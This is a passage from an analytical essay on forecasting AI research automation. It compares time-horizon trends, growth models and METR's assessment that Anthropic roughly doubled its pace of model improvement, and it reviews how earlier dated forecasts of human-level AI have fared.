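Some rough arithmetic shows how the slope depends on the mix. In Kwa's simpler timelines model, computing power currently grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. Together that is 3.7 doublings of effective compute a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times a year, so each doubling of effective compute has been worth about 0.9 doublings of the horizon. If that exchange rate holds, we can change the inputs:

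- If growth in computing power falls to 1.25-fold a year, the horizon doubles every 5 months.
- If AI's help makes software progress twice as fast, the horizon doubles every 2.2 months.
- If both happen, the horizon doubles every 2.7 months.

A larger slowdown in chip or staff growth could cancel out AI's help, so a straight trend line is weak evidence that AI isn't speeding up research. A bend in the line, such as the break found in Anthropic's capability scores, doesn't show what caused it. Much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also has several plausible interpretations.

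### Will the curve bend upwards?

On an exponential trend, the horizon is finite at every date. But an AI that could do any task a skilled human can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the curve must become superexponential before then, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last.

Another reason to expect this is that long tasks may not need many new skills. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably learn to run a two-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may require abilities the AI doesn't have at all.

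The original *AI 2027* timelines model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, then all the doublings together take

$$T(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=10T.$$

A first doubling of four months leads to an infinite horizon after 40 months.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized this curve in June 2025, partly because $10T$ doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An AI that could only do one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do week-long tasks. titotal also objected that the curve had no empirical support, because it fitted METR's past data badly when extended backwards, and that the general arguments for acceleration didn't justify this particular formula.

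The AI Futures Project conceded some faults in the model but defended the possibility of a superexponential curve. It thought the argument from unlimited horizons was strong and that forecasters had to use judgement where they had no data. In its December 2025 model, it replaced the fixed 10% with an adjustable parameter and made the curve depend on effective compute instead of time. By August 2026, it listed disagreement over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons.

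titotal was right about the evidence available in 2025. METR tested a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better. The argument from unlimited horizons is sound as far as it goes, but it gives no date for the bend. The curve could stay exponential until well after AI has replaced a company's programmers.

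The doubling times since then don't show whether the trend is superexponential. They got shorter around 2024, as they would on a superexponential curve. A one-off change in training would also shorten them, and AI companies did begin to use much more reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days that METR had measured earlier for the period since 2024.

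The recent data are compatible with very different futures. For example, two curves can both go from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026. One doubles every 3.9 months, while the other takes 4.9 months for the first doubling and 10% less time for each doubling after that than for the one before. The table shows how many more months each curve needs from November 2026.

| Task length | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
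|---|---|---|
| One month | 8 | 5 |
| One year | 22 | 13 |
| Ten years | 35 | 17 |
| A century | 48 | 20 |
| Any length | never | 28 |

The shape of the trend hardly matters for a month-long horizon, but it matters enormously if replacing a company's programmers takes a horizon of decades. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. Uncertainty about the required horizon and uncertainty about the trend's shape therefore make each other worse.

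The AI Futures Model uses a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor to set the shape of the horizon curve. Measuring effective compute in doublings, the factor is the ratio of the amount needed for one doubling of the horizon to the amount needed for the previous one. The curve is exponential when the factor is 1 and superexponential when it is below 1. METR points out in its February 2026 note that changing this one number can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The size of the effect also depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's settings, a purely exponential curve gives 2035.

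### Forecasting without the time horizon

Kwa built the eight-parameter model partly to avoid this sensitivity. It follows $f$, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes an S-shaped relationship with effective compute $E$:

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\left(\frac{E}{E_{1/2}}\right)^{v}$$

$E_{1/2}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ measures how quickly automation increases as AI becomes more capable. To go from 50% to 99% of tasks, effective compute has to grow from $E_{1/2}$ by a factor of $99^{1/v}$. Kwa's range for $1/v$ is 1.5 to 4.2, so that factor could be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 240 million. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, this would take under three years at the low end and seven and a half years at the high end.

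This is why automation speed is one of the two inputs that most affect the model's median date of 2032. The other is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The relative importance of labour and chips has little effect, because both grow fast in the model. Even if ideas get harder to find at close to the steepest rate in Kwa's range, 99% automation arrives in 2034, and a median date after 2036 requires slow automation as well. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

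That conclusion is only as reliable as the ranges, which are educated guesses. The model also assumes an S-shaped curve, which rules out superexponential growth in capability unless the inputs grow superexponentially. Time-horizon forecasters disagree about whether to expect such growth, and assuming it away tends to push the model's forecasts later. Kwa doesn't use the model to date the milestones that come after automation.

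### How soon could anyone tell?

A forecaster who can't know the shape in advance may be able to learn it from the data in time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works out how long that would take under nearly ideal conditions.

In their model, AI does all the research, and progress comes as separate ideas that arrive at random. Each idea multiplies software quality by a fixed factor. If the returns to research are above 1, each idea also shortens the average wait for the next. They use the same values for $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the starting pace as Chan and colleagues. If each idea improves the software only very slightly, progress is smooth and software quality reaches infinity after about 17 months.

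An observer then has to decide whether progress is steadily exponential or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each idea speeds up the arrival of the next by a small fraction $\ell$, the number of ideas the observer needs to see is about

$$n\approx 3.2\,\ell^{-2/3}.$$

The table gives their exact results for ideas of different sizes, with the pace of progress worked out from the same model.

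| Improvement per idea | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | Pace by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 3 times |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11 times |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | about 90 times |

When progress consists of many small ideas, the observer can tell while most of the time is still left. But if each idea doubles the software's quality, the observer needs nine ideas to tell. By then the software is about 500 times better, and on average less than two months remain.

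Real observers have a harder job than the observer in the model, who sees every idea as it arrives and knows the starting pace, when acceleration would have begun and exactly how strong it would be. Li and colleagues estimate, without a proof, that not knowing the starting pace would raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown, no fixed number of ideas can rule out every possible acceleration, because it could always be slightly weaker than the test can detect. The 5% error rate also applies only when the test is used once, so repeating it after every idea would produce more false alarms.

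The model may be too pessimistic in other ways. The waits between ideas are very irregular in the model, but a large advance that depends on many small steps would probably arrive more predictably. A company can also observe things the model leaves out, such as how much of the research its AI is doing. Li and colleagues also leave out shortages of chips and data, and they present their dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

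The result is still relevant to METR's trend. The trend gains a new point only when a company releases a better model, and *Time Horizon 1.1* had just 11 models that were the best available when they were released. That number is closer to the nine large ideas than to the 130 small ones. An acceleration could be far along before there were enough points to confirm it.

Li and colleagues also show that as progress speeds up, the forecast's range narrows in months but not as a proportion of the time left, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter. With ideas that double the software's quality, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times.

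Uncertainty about the returns to research gives the forecast a long tail. Li and colleagues use a spread of values for these returns, based on a published estimate, and count only cases where progress accelerates. In the smooth version of the model, the median wait is 17 months, with a 7% chance of more than ten years. The average wait is infinite because values just above 1 lead to extremely long waits, so a forecaster in this position should report a median and a range instead.

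### Labour uplift and revenue

Of the two measures that the AI Futures Project added in August 2026, coding uplift has the clearer threshold for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's central guess for that threshold is 20, while the full AI Futures Model gives 32. Using 32 in the simple extrapolation described earlier would delay its forecast date by less than four months, from May 2028 to about September 2028.

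Today's uplift is harder to estimate. Kokotajlo's guess of 2 is a compromise between very different numbers. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, the typical answer was 4. Kwa estimates from the code merged at Anthropic that the uplift for researchers there is more than 2, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The simple extrapolation gives May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

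The growth rate is no better known. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five months out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The survey figures can't establish a trend or its shape, because there are only two of them and they are hard to compare. The earlier one is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey.

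Uplift has an advantage over the time horizon when AI is changing the pace of research, because it measures AI's contribution directly, whereas the time horizon could double on schedule whether or not AI was helping. But a steady doubling time for uplift still depends on how fast AI improves, which in turn depends on chips, staff and AI's help with research. The simple version of the method ignores changes in these, while the full model recalculates them as it runs.

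The other new measure is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The AI Futures Project relates revenue to capability instead of extending it over time. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year. In the model, if AI research speeds up, capability rises faster, and so does revenue. This improves on extending revenue over time, but revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, and the threshold is still a guess.

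All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously drawn towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for uplift.

The forecasters' final dates were much further apart than the methods. These are their forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

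| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland set his dates later than the model's because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. Halstead thought the model was too confident that the Automated Coder would arrive soon, and lowered the probability of it arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model's forecast.

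## Has AI already changed the pace of AI research?

All of these forecasts depend on how much AI already speeds up research, which outsiders can rarely observe. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records in unusual detail. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was now the main reason for the faster pace.

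Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

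METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR may also have reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers therefore can't check much of METR's case, though it may still be right.

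### Two years of progress in one

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

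The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on an assumption about how much harder the difficult tasks are than the easy ones, which analysts need to convert the number of tasks a model completes into a measure of ability. If many tasks are about equally difficult, a small gain in ability can look like a big jump. With other assumptions, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The published benchmark data alone could therefore support almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

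When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 20 points a year instead of 15, a recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration of only about 1.45.

METR's overall estimate of about 2 also draws on the redacted evidence. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that nobody knows how well it applies to more complex work. AP (2026) summarized it more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

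Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, but it suggests that METR's figure doesn't depend on an unusual interpretation of those data.

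### Is AI the cause?

The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used this guess to infer a 1.7-fold speedup, which led them to bring their forecasts forward.

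The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Hiring is a less likely explanation than it may seem, because leading AI companies were already more than doubling their staff each year, and the old pace of progress reflected that growth. To raise the pace by hiring, Anthropic would have needed to hire faster than before. If quadrupling the staff doubles the pace of software research, a large acceleration would have required several times as many researchers as the old hiring trend would have supplied. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic hired that many, but METR had the headcount data.

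So far, AI has contributed mainly by helping people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So the pace may have doubled while people were still running the research. A forecaster who planned to correct for AI's help only after the Automated Coder arrived would have started too late.

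### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked backwards from its result to estimate how much AI must help each researcher for the overall pace to double. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she arrives at a labour uplift of perhaps 10, in three steps.

The first step goes from overall pace to software. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so the algorithms have to improve at more than twice the old rate to double the overall pace. If software had produced a share $s$ of the earlier progress, and the overall pace is now $P$ times what it was, software progress must be

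$$M = 1+\frac{P-1}{s}$$

times as fast. For a doubled pace, this gives 2.5 if software's share was two thirds and 3 if it was half. Cotra also arrives at about 2.5 to 3, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step converts the software speedup into an equivalent increase in labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and that each can partly substitute for the other. Labour then has an exponent of one half, so making software progress $M$ times as fast takes $M^2$ times as much labour, and a speedup of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much.

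Both steps are sensitive to the numbers used. The table shows the labour uplift for METR's central estimate and for the lowest and highest values that wouldn't have surprised METR, assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration and that software's share was two thirds.

| Overall pace | Software progress | Labour uplift, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
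| 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 7.2 | 16 | 100 |

All three exponents are within the range that Redwood Research finds at least somewhat plausible. Cotra's reasoning shows fairly convincingly that the labour uplift is larger than the acceleration it causes, but gives much less information about the size of the uplift.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a company needs ever more labour to maintain the new pace. The number of human researchers is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply the rest of that labour. Cotra therefore raises the estimate of 4–9 to "maybe" 10 once progress has been faster for several months.

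Her answer depends on how long AI has been speeding up research. Suppose software normally triples in quality each year, and each doubling in quality makes further percentage gains twice as hard. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, software would be about 1.5 times better than on the old trend. Holding that pace would take 1.5 squared, or about 2.3, times as much labour, which raises the required uplift in the middle of the table from 6.3 to about 14. After a full year, the required uplift would be about 170, and nobody reports anything close to that. The AI-driven part of the acceleration is therefore probably much less than a year old, unless ideas get harder to find more slowly than this example assumes.

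Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world, doing everything, including reading and talking, ten times faster. Giving each researcher nine assistants would help much less, because ten people have to coordinate. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### What Anthropic's staff report

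Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to a staff estimate of about 12, which comes from informal Slack polls. Employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster Anthropic's most capable internal model made them at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Staff reports have been a poor measure before. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and how the questions were framed, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Developers in one of its studies had overestimated how much AI helped them. In February 2026, however, METR (2026) reported that newer models, unlike those of early 2025, did seem to make developers faster.

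Even inflated answers can show roughly when AI's help began to matter. The table applies Cotra's assumptions to four of Anthropic's staff estimates, taken at face value, with software again accounting for two thirds of earlier progress. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. The November 2025 figure is the median for heavy users. It comes from wunan, a LessWrong user who passed it on from a discussion of Anthropic's results and suspected it was inflated.

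| Date | Reported labour uplift | Implied software progress | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.25 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| November 2025 | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| April 2026 | 4 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 times | 2.6 times |

The surveys aren't strictly comparable, but even taken at face value, staff reports from autumn 2025 imply that AI helped far too little to double the pace. This fits METR's judgement that something else contributed to the early acceleration. The last figure is higher than METR's central estimate, as we'd expect if staff overestimate how much AI helps them or if ideas are getting harder to find.

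### Does more code mean more research?

Anthropic also has records of what its engineers produce. Kwa used the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer to infer a labour uplift of about 2.8. The square root in that calculation comes from an assumption about how coding and other work combine. Suppose a researcher's output is

$$C^{\,a}N^{\,1-a},$$

where $C$ is the amount of coding done, $N$ is the amount of everything else, and $a$ is the share of time that coding used to take. With this formula, researchers get the most done by keeping the same split of their time, however fast coding becomes. If they produce eight times as much code in the same hours and do everything else at the old speed, their output rises by a factor of $8^a$. That is about 2.8 if coding took half their time, but only 1.9 if it took 30%.

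The opposite extreme is to assume that each piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish at most twice as much research, which would need at most twice as much code. Under this assumption, code could not increase eightfold unless most of the extra code were less useful than the old code.

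The increase is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck outside coding if the new code is about as useful as the old, which it may not be. A team that can build every idea with little effort will build many weak ones it would once have discarded, and may find good ones about as often as before. If the amount of useful code had only doubled, the first formula would give an uplift of 1.4.

The more recent numbers have the same problem. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's formula would convert a 45-fold increase into an uplift of 6.7. But the reported multiple rose from 8 to 45 within a single quarter, although the two figures have different baselines. The jump may reflect a change in how engineers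 work, or in what Anthropic counts, more than an increase in useful research.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This measure is more relevant to forecasters than lines of code, but it uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which are in effect rating how much work they lead themselves.

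Work led by Claude can't account for most of the uplift. If Claude leads 26% of the work and people still lead as much as they did before, the total has risen by only about 35%. A labour uplift of 5 or 10 would have to come mostly from faster or better work on projects that people lead. This agrees with Anthropic's report that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing research goals.

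### The sceptical case

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Ramez Naam questioned whether recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one, was leading to a very fast takeoff (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam, 2026). His earlier comparison of METR's time horizons with AI companies' internal work supports one reason for doubt. If gains on well-specified tasks carry over poorly to real projects, progress on a benchmark can speed up without AI becoming much more useful to researchers.

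METR's assessment is only partial evidence that AI helps with real projects, because it also measures well-specified tasks. But building a better model is a real project, so if AI has caused Anthropic to improve its models faster, AI must be useful for at least that kind of work. This argument depends on evidence that AI caused the faster improvement, and most of that evidence is secret.

Another possibility is that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Anthropic's Mythos is in a larger model class than its Opus series, and moving to a larger model can bring a big gain that the company can't repeat every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped at Mythos and its rate did not otherwise change.

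The later data suggest more than a one-time jump. Anthropic's newer internal models scored higher than a return to the old trend would predict, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old slope. If progress had jumped once and then returned to the old slope, the estimate should have fallen over time. However, dprkay found that a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. On this reading, about 70% of the apparent increase in slope is real, but projecting the 1.9 rate forward would overstate future progress.

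Suppose the old trend was 15 points a year. Over the next year, a return to that pace would add 15 points, the jump with a steeper slope would add about 24, and METR's trend would add 29. A forecaster whose next milestone is 30 points away would expect it in about 24, 15 or 12 months, respectively. The newer models make the 24-month wait less plausible, but they do little to show whether 15 or 12 months is more likely.

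Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. If a company starts focusing more on the kinds of tasks in its tests, its scores will rise faster without an equal gain in general ability. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard questions, so each new model's score depends on fewer tasks. METR saw other measures of progress that may settle the matter, but they aren't public. One possible explanation METR offers for the 1.4, but has not established, is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If so, the acceleration at Anthropic is less likely to be an illusion.

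Staff reports are unreliable, but this is less of a problem for the estimate of the overall pace, because METR can calculate the 1.9 without asking anyone how productive they feel. The doubts apply more to the estimates of labour uplift and of AI's share of the acceleration, which rely partly on interviews.

### Beyond Anthropic

One company's acceleration is weaker evidence about the whole field's pace. METR's figure of 1.4 for models from all developers suggests a smaller change. Other data show faster progress across the industry, but they mostly don't isolate AI's contribution.

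Epoch AI looked for acceleration since 2023 in four measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, and found strong evidence of it in three. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as fast as that of other models. People can produce a change like this without AI's help, by discovering a better training method. So although a break in a trend means that forecast dates based on the old trend need revising, it doesn't show that AI caused the break by speeding up research.

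The gains from a new method may also run out. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. This hasn't happened so far, as the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November still amounts to almost exactly tenfold growth a year. This is evidence that the faster trend has lasted, though AI's help could be offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have begun.

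An industry's total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

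For example, suppose one company's revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and another's grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows about 4-fold when the faster company earns a tenth of it, but almost 7-fold when it earns half, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the industry's revenue. If it could, the industry would be growing faster than before, but higher sales would still be indirect evidence about research, because customers may simply have found more uses for AI that is improving at the same rate.

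### What a faster pace says about the feedback loop

The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it will keep speeding up. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson says he now thinks AI is much more likely to fully automate AI research soon, because it is already better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. He thinks an intelligence explosion is only moderately more likely than he did before, since that depends on what happens after full automation.

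Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links, each of which can be stronger or weaker. More capable AI has to supply more labour, that labour has to produce more research even when chips for experiments are scarce, and the research has to improve the AI. The first link now looks much stronger to him because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.

The evidence on chips is less clear. Davidson rules out the strictest versions of the view that a shortage of experiment compute makes extra labour almost worthless, because AI could then hardly have doubled the pace. A shortage could still become important later, since the growth models predict that it would get worse as labour outgrows the supply of chips. A first doubling is therefore weak evidence about later ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year,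 but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

There is still a case for acceleration even if AI supplied less of the extra labour than METR thinks. Some other change must then have made progress easier, such as the move to more reinforcement learning. Davidson points out that this would be evidence that a given increase in research effort yields more improvement than he had thought. A sceptic who accepts the faster pace but not METR's 80% should therefore lower their estimate of how much labour better AI adds, and raise their estimate of how much research improves AI. Both estimates affect how far we should expect progress to accelerate once AI does all the research.

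## How have dated forecasts fared so far?

No forecaster's date for a superhuman AI researcher has arrived yet, so nobody can check those forecasts against events. But people have been predicting dates for human-level AI for decades, and the AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its dates since April 2025 and explained why.

### Forecasts from computing power

In the oldest quantitative method, the forecaster estimates how many operations a brain performs per second, then works out when computers will match it. The AI Futures Project lists the main examples. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. That same year, Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

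This method extrapolates hardware growth and leaves out software research, whether people or machines do it. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. The largest supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, before his first forecast date, but nobody knew how to write the software.

According to the project, these forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with others made at the time. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates fit many current forecasts, but until those dates arrive, this shows only that forecasters agree.

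In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. She also allowed for better algorithms, and her median forecast was about 2050. She assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate, with no contribution from AI.

That rate was far too low, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards a much more general AI and settled on about 30% a year, or a halving every 32 months. The actual rate was about 200% a year, or a halving every eight months. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

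As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In her model, human-level AI required roughly twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute. That increase takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

People did nearly all the AI research in those years, so the feedback loop contributed almost nothing to this error. Mismeasuring the pace of human research can by itself put a forecast off by decades. The model was also overconfident, assigning less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, had criticized it for treating the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range.

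Tom Davidson added the feedback loop in 2023. In his model, AI takes over research tasks in software and hardware, which speeds up the automation of the remaining tasks. With his settings, the model gave 2040. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, reports that he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

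According to the later post, adding the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model and got 2030. Davidson had also set algorithmic progress much too low. Correcting the ordinary inputs moved the date by about 13 years, more than the ten years from adding the loop.

### One team's dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a better test of the objection because its models have included the feedback loop from the start. The median dates below come from two of its forecasters. The Automated Coder milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder and much easier than the superhuman AI researcher.

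| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | after March 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

March 2027 is the date in the *AI 2027* scenario, which was faster than its authors' medians.

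The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down roughly as follows:

- New estimates of the model's settings, mostly for the time horizon, added one year.
- Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives added two years.
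- Slower expected growth in a leading company's chips and staff added one year.
- Counting experiment chips as a separate input to research added one year.

Very little of the five-year change came from new evidence about AI. About 0.6 years came from time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than expected. Three years came from remodelling how research responds to AI's help. The first model did not account for ideas getting harder to find, and it overestimated how much partly capable AIs speed up research. A bug caused about half of that overestimate.

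Lifland's own date moved by only about two years because he had never fully trusted the first model. It had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes, which the model did turn out to contain.

The dates then moved earlier again, this time mostly because of new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited METR's revised time horizons and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

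Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% success from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Dividing the threshold by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly half a year at four months per doubling. So about a third of the total change in his date came from a new guess about what the data mean, rather than from the data themselves.

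Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their team's scenario, *AI 2027*, with events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, and the forecasts moved only slightly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the measure of how much AI was speeding up software research was much further behind than the others. This was partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

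Ramez Naam's comparison is much less favourable to the scenario. Naam calculated that the time horizons in *AI 2027*, at 80% success, were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 114 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, or about two years at the recent pace. But some of this gap is the usual difference between tests and real projects, and that part is weak evidence about whether the team got the pace right.

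### The miss of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment in November. In August, even the team's most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that speedup at less than 4%.

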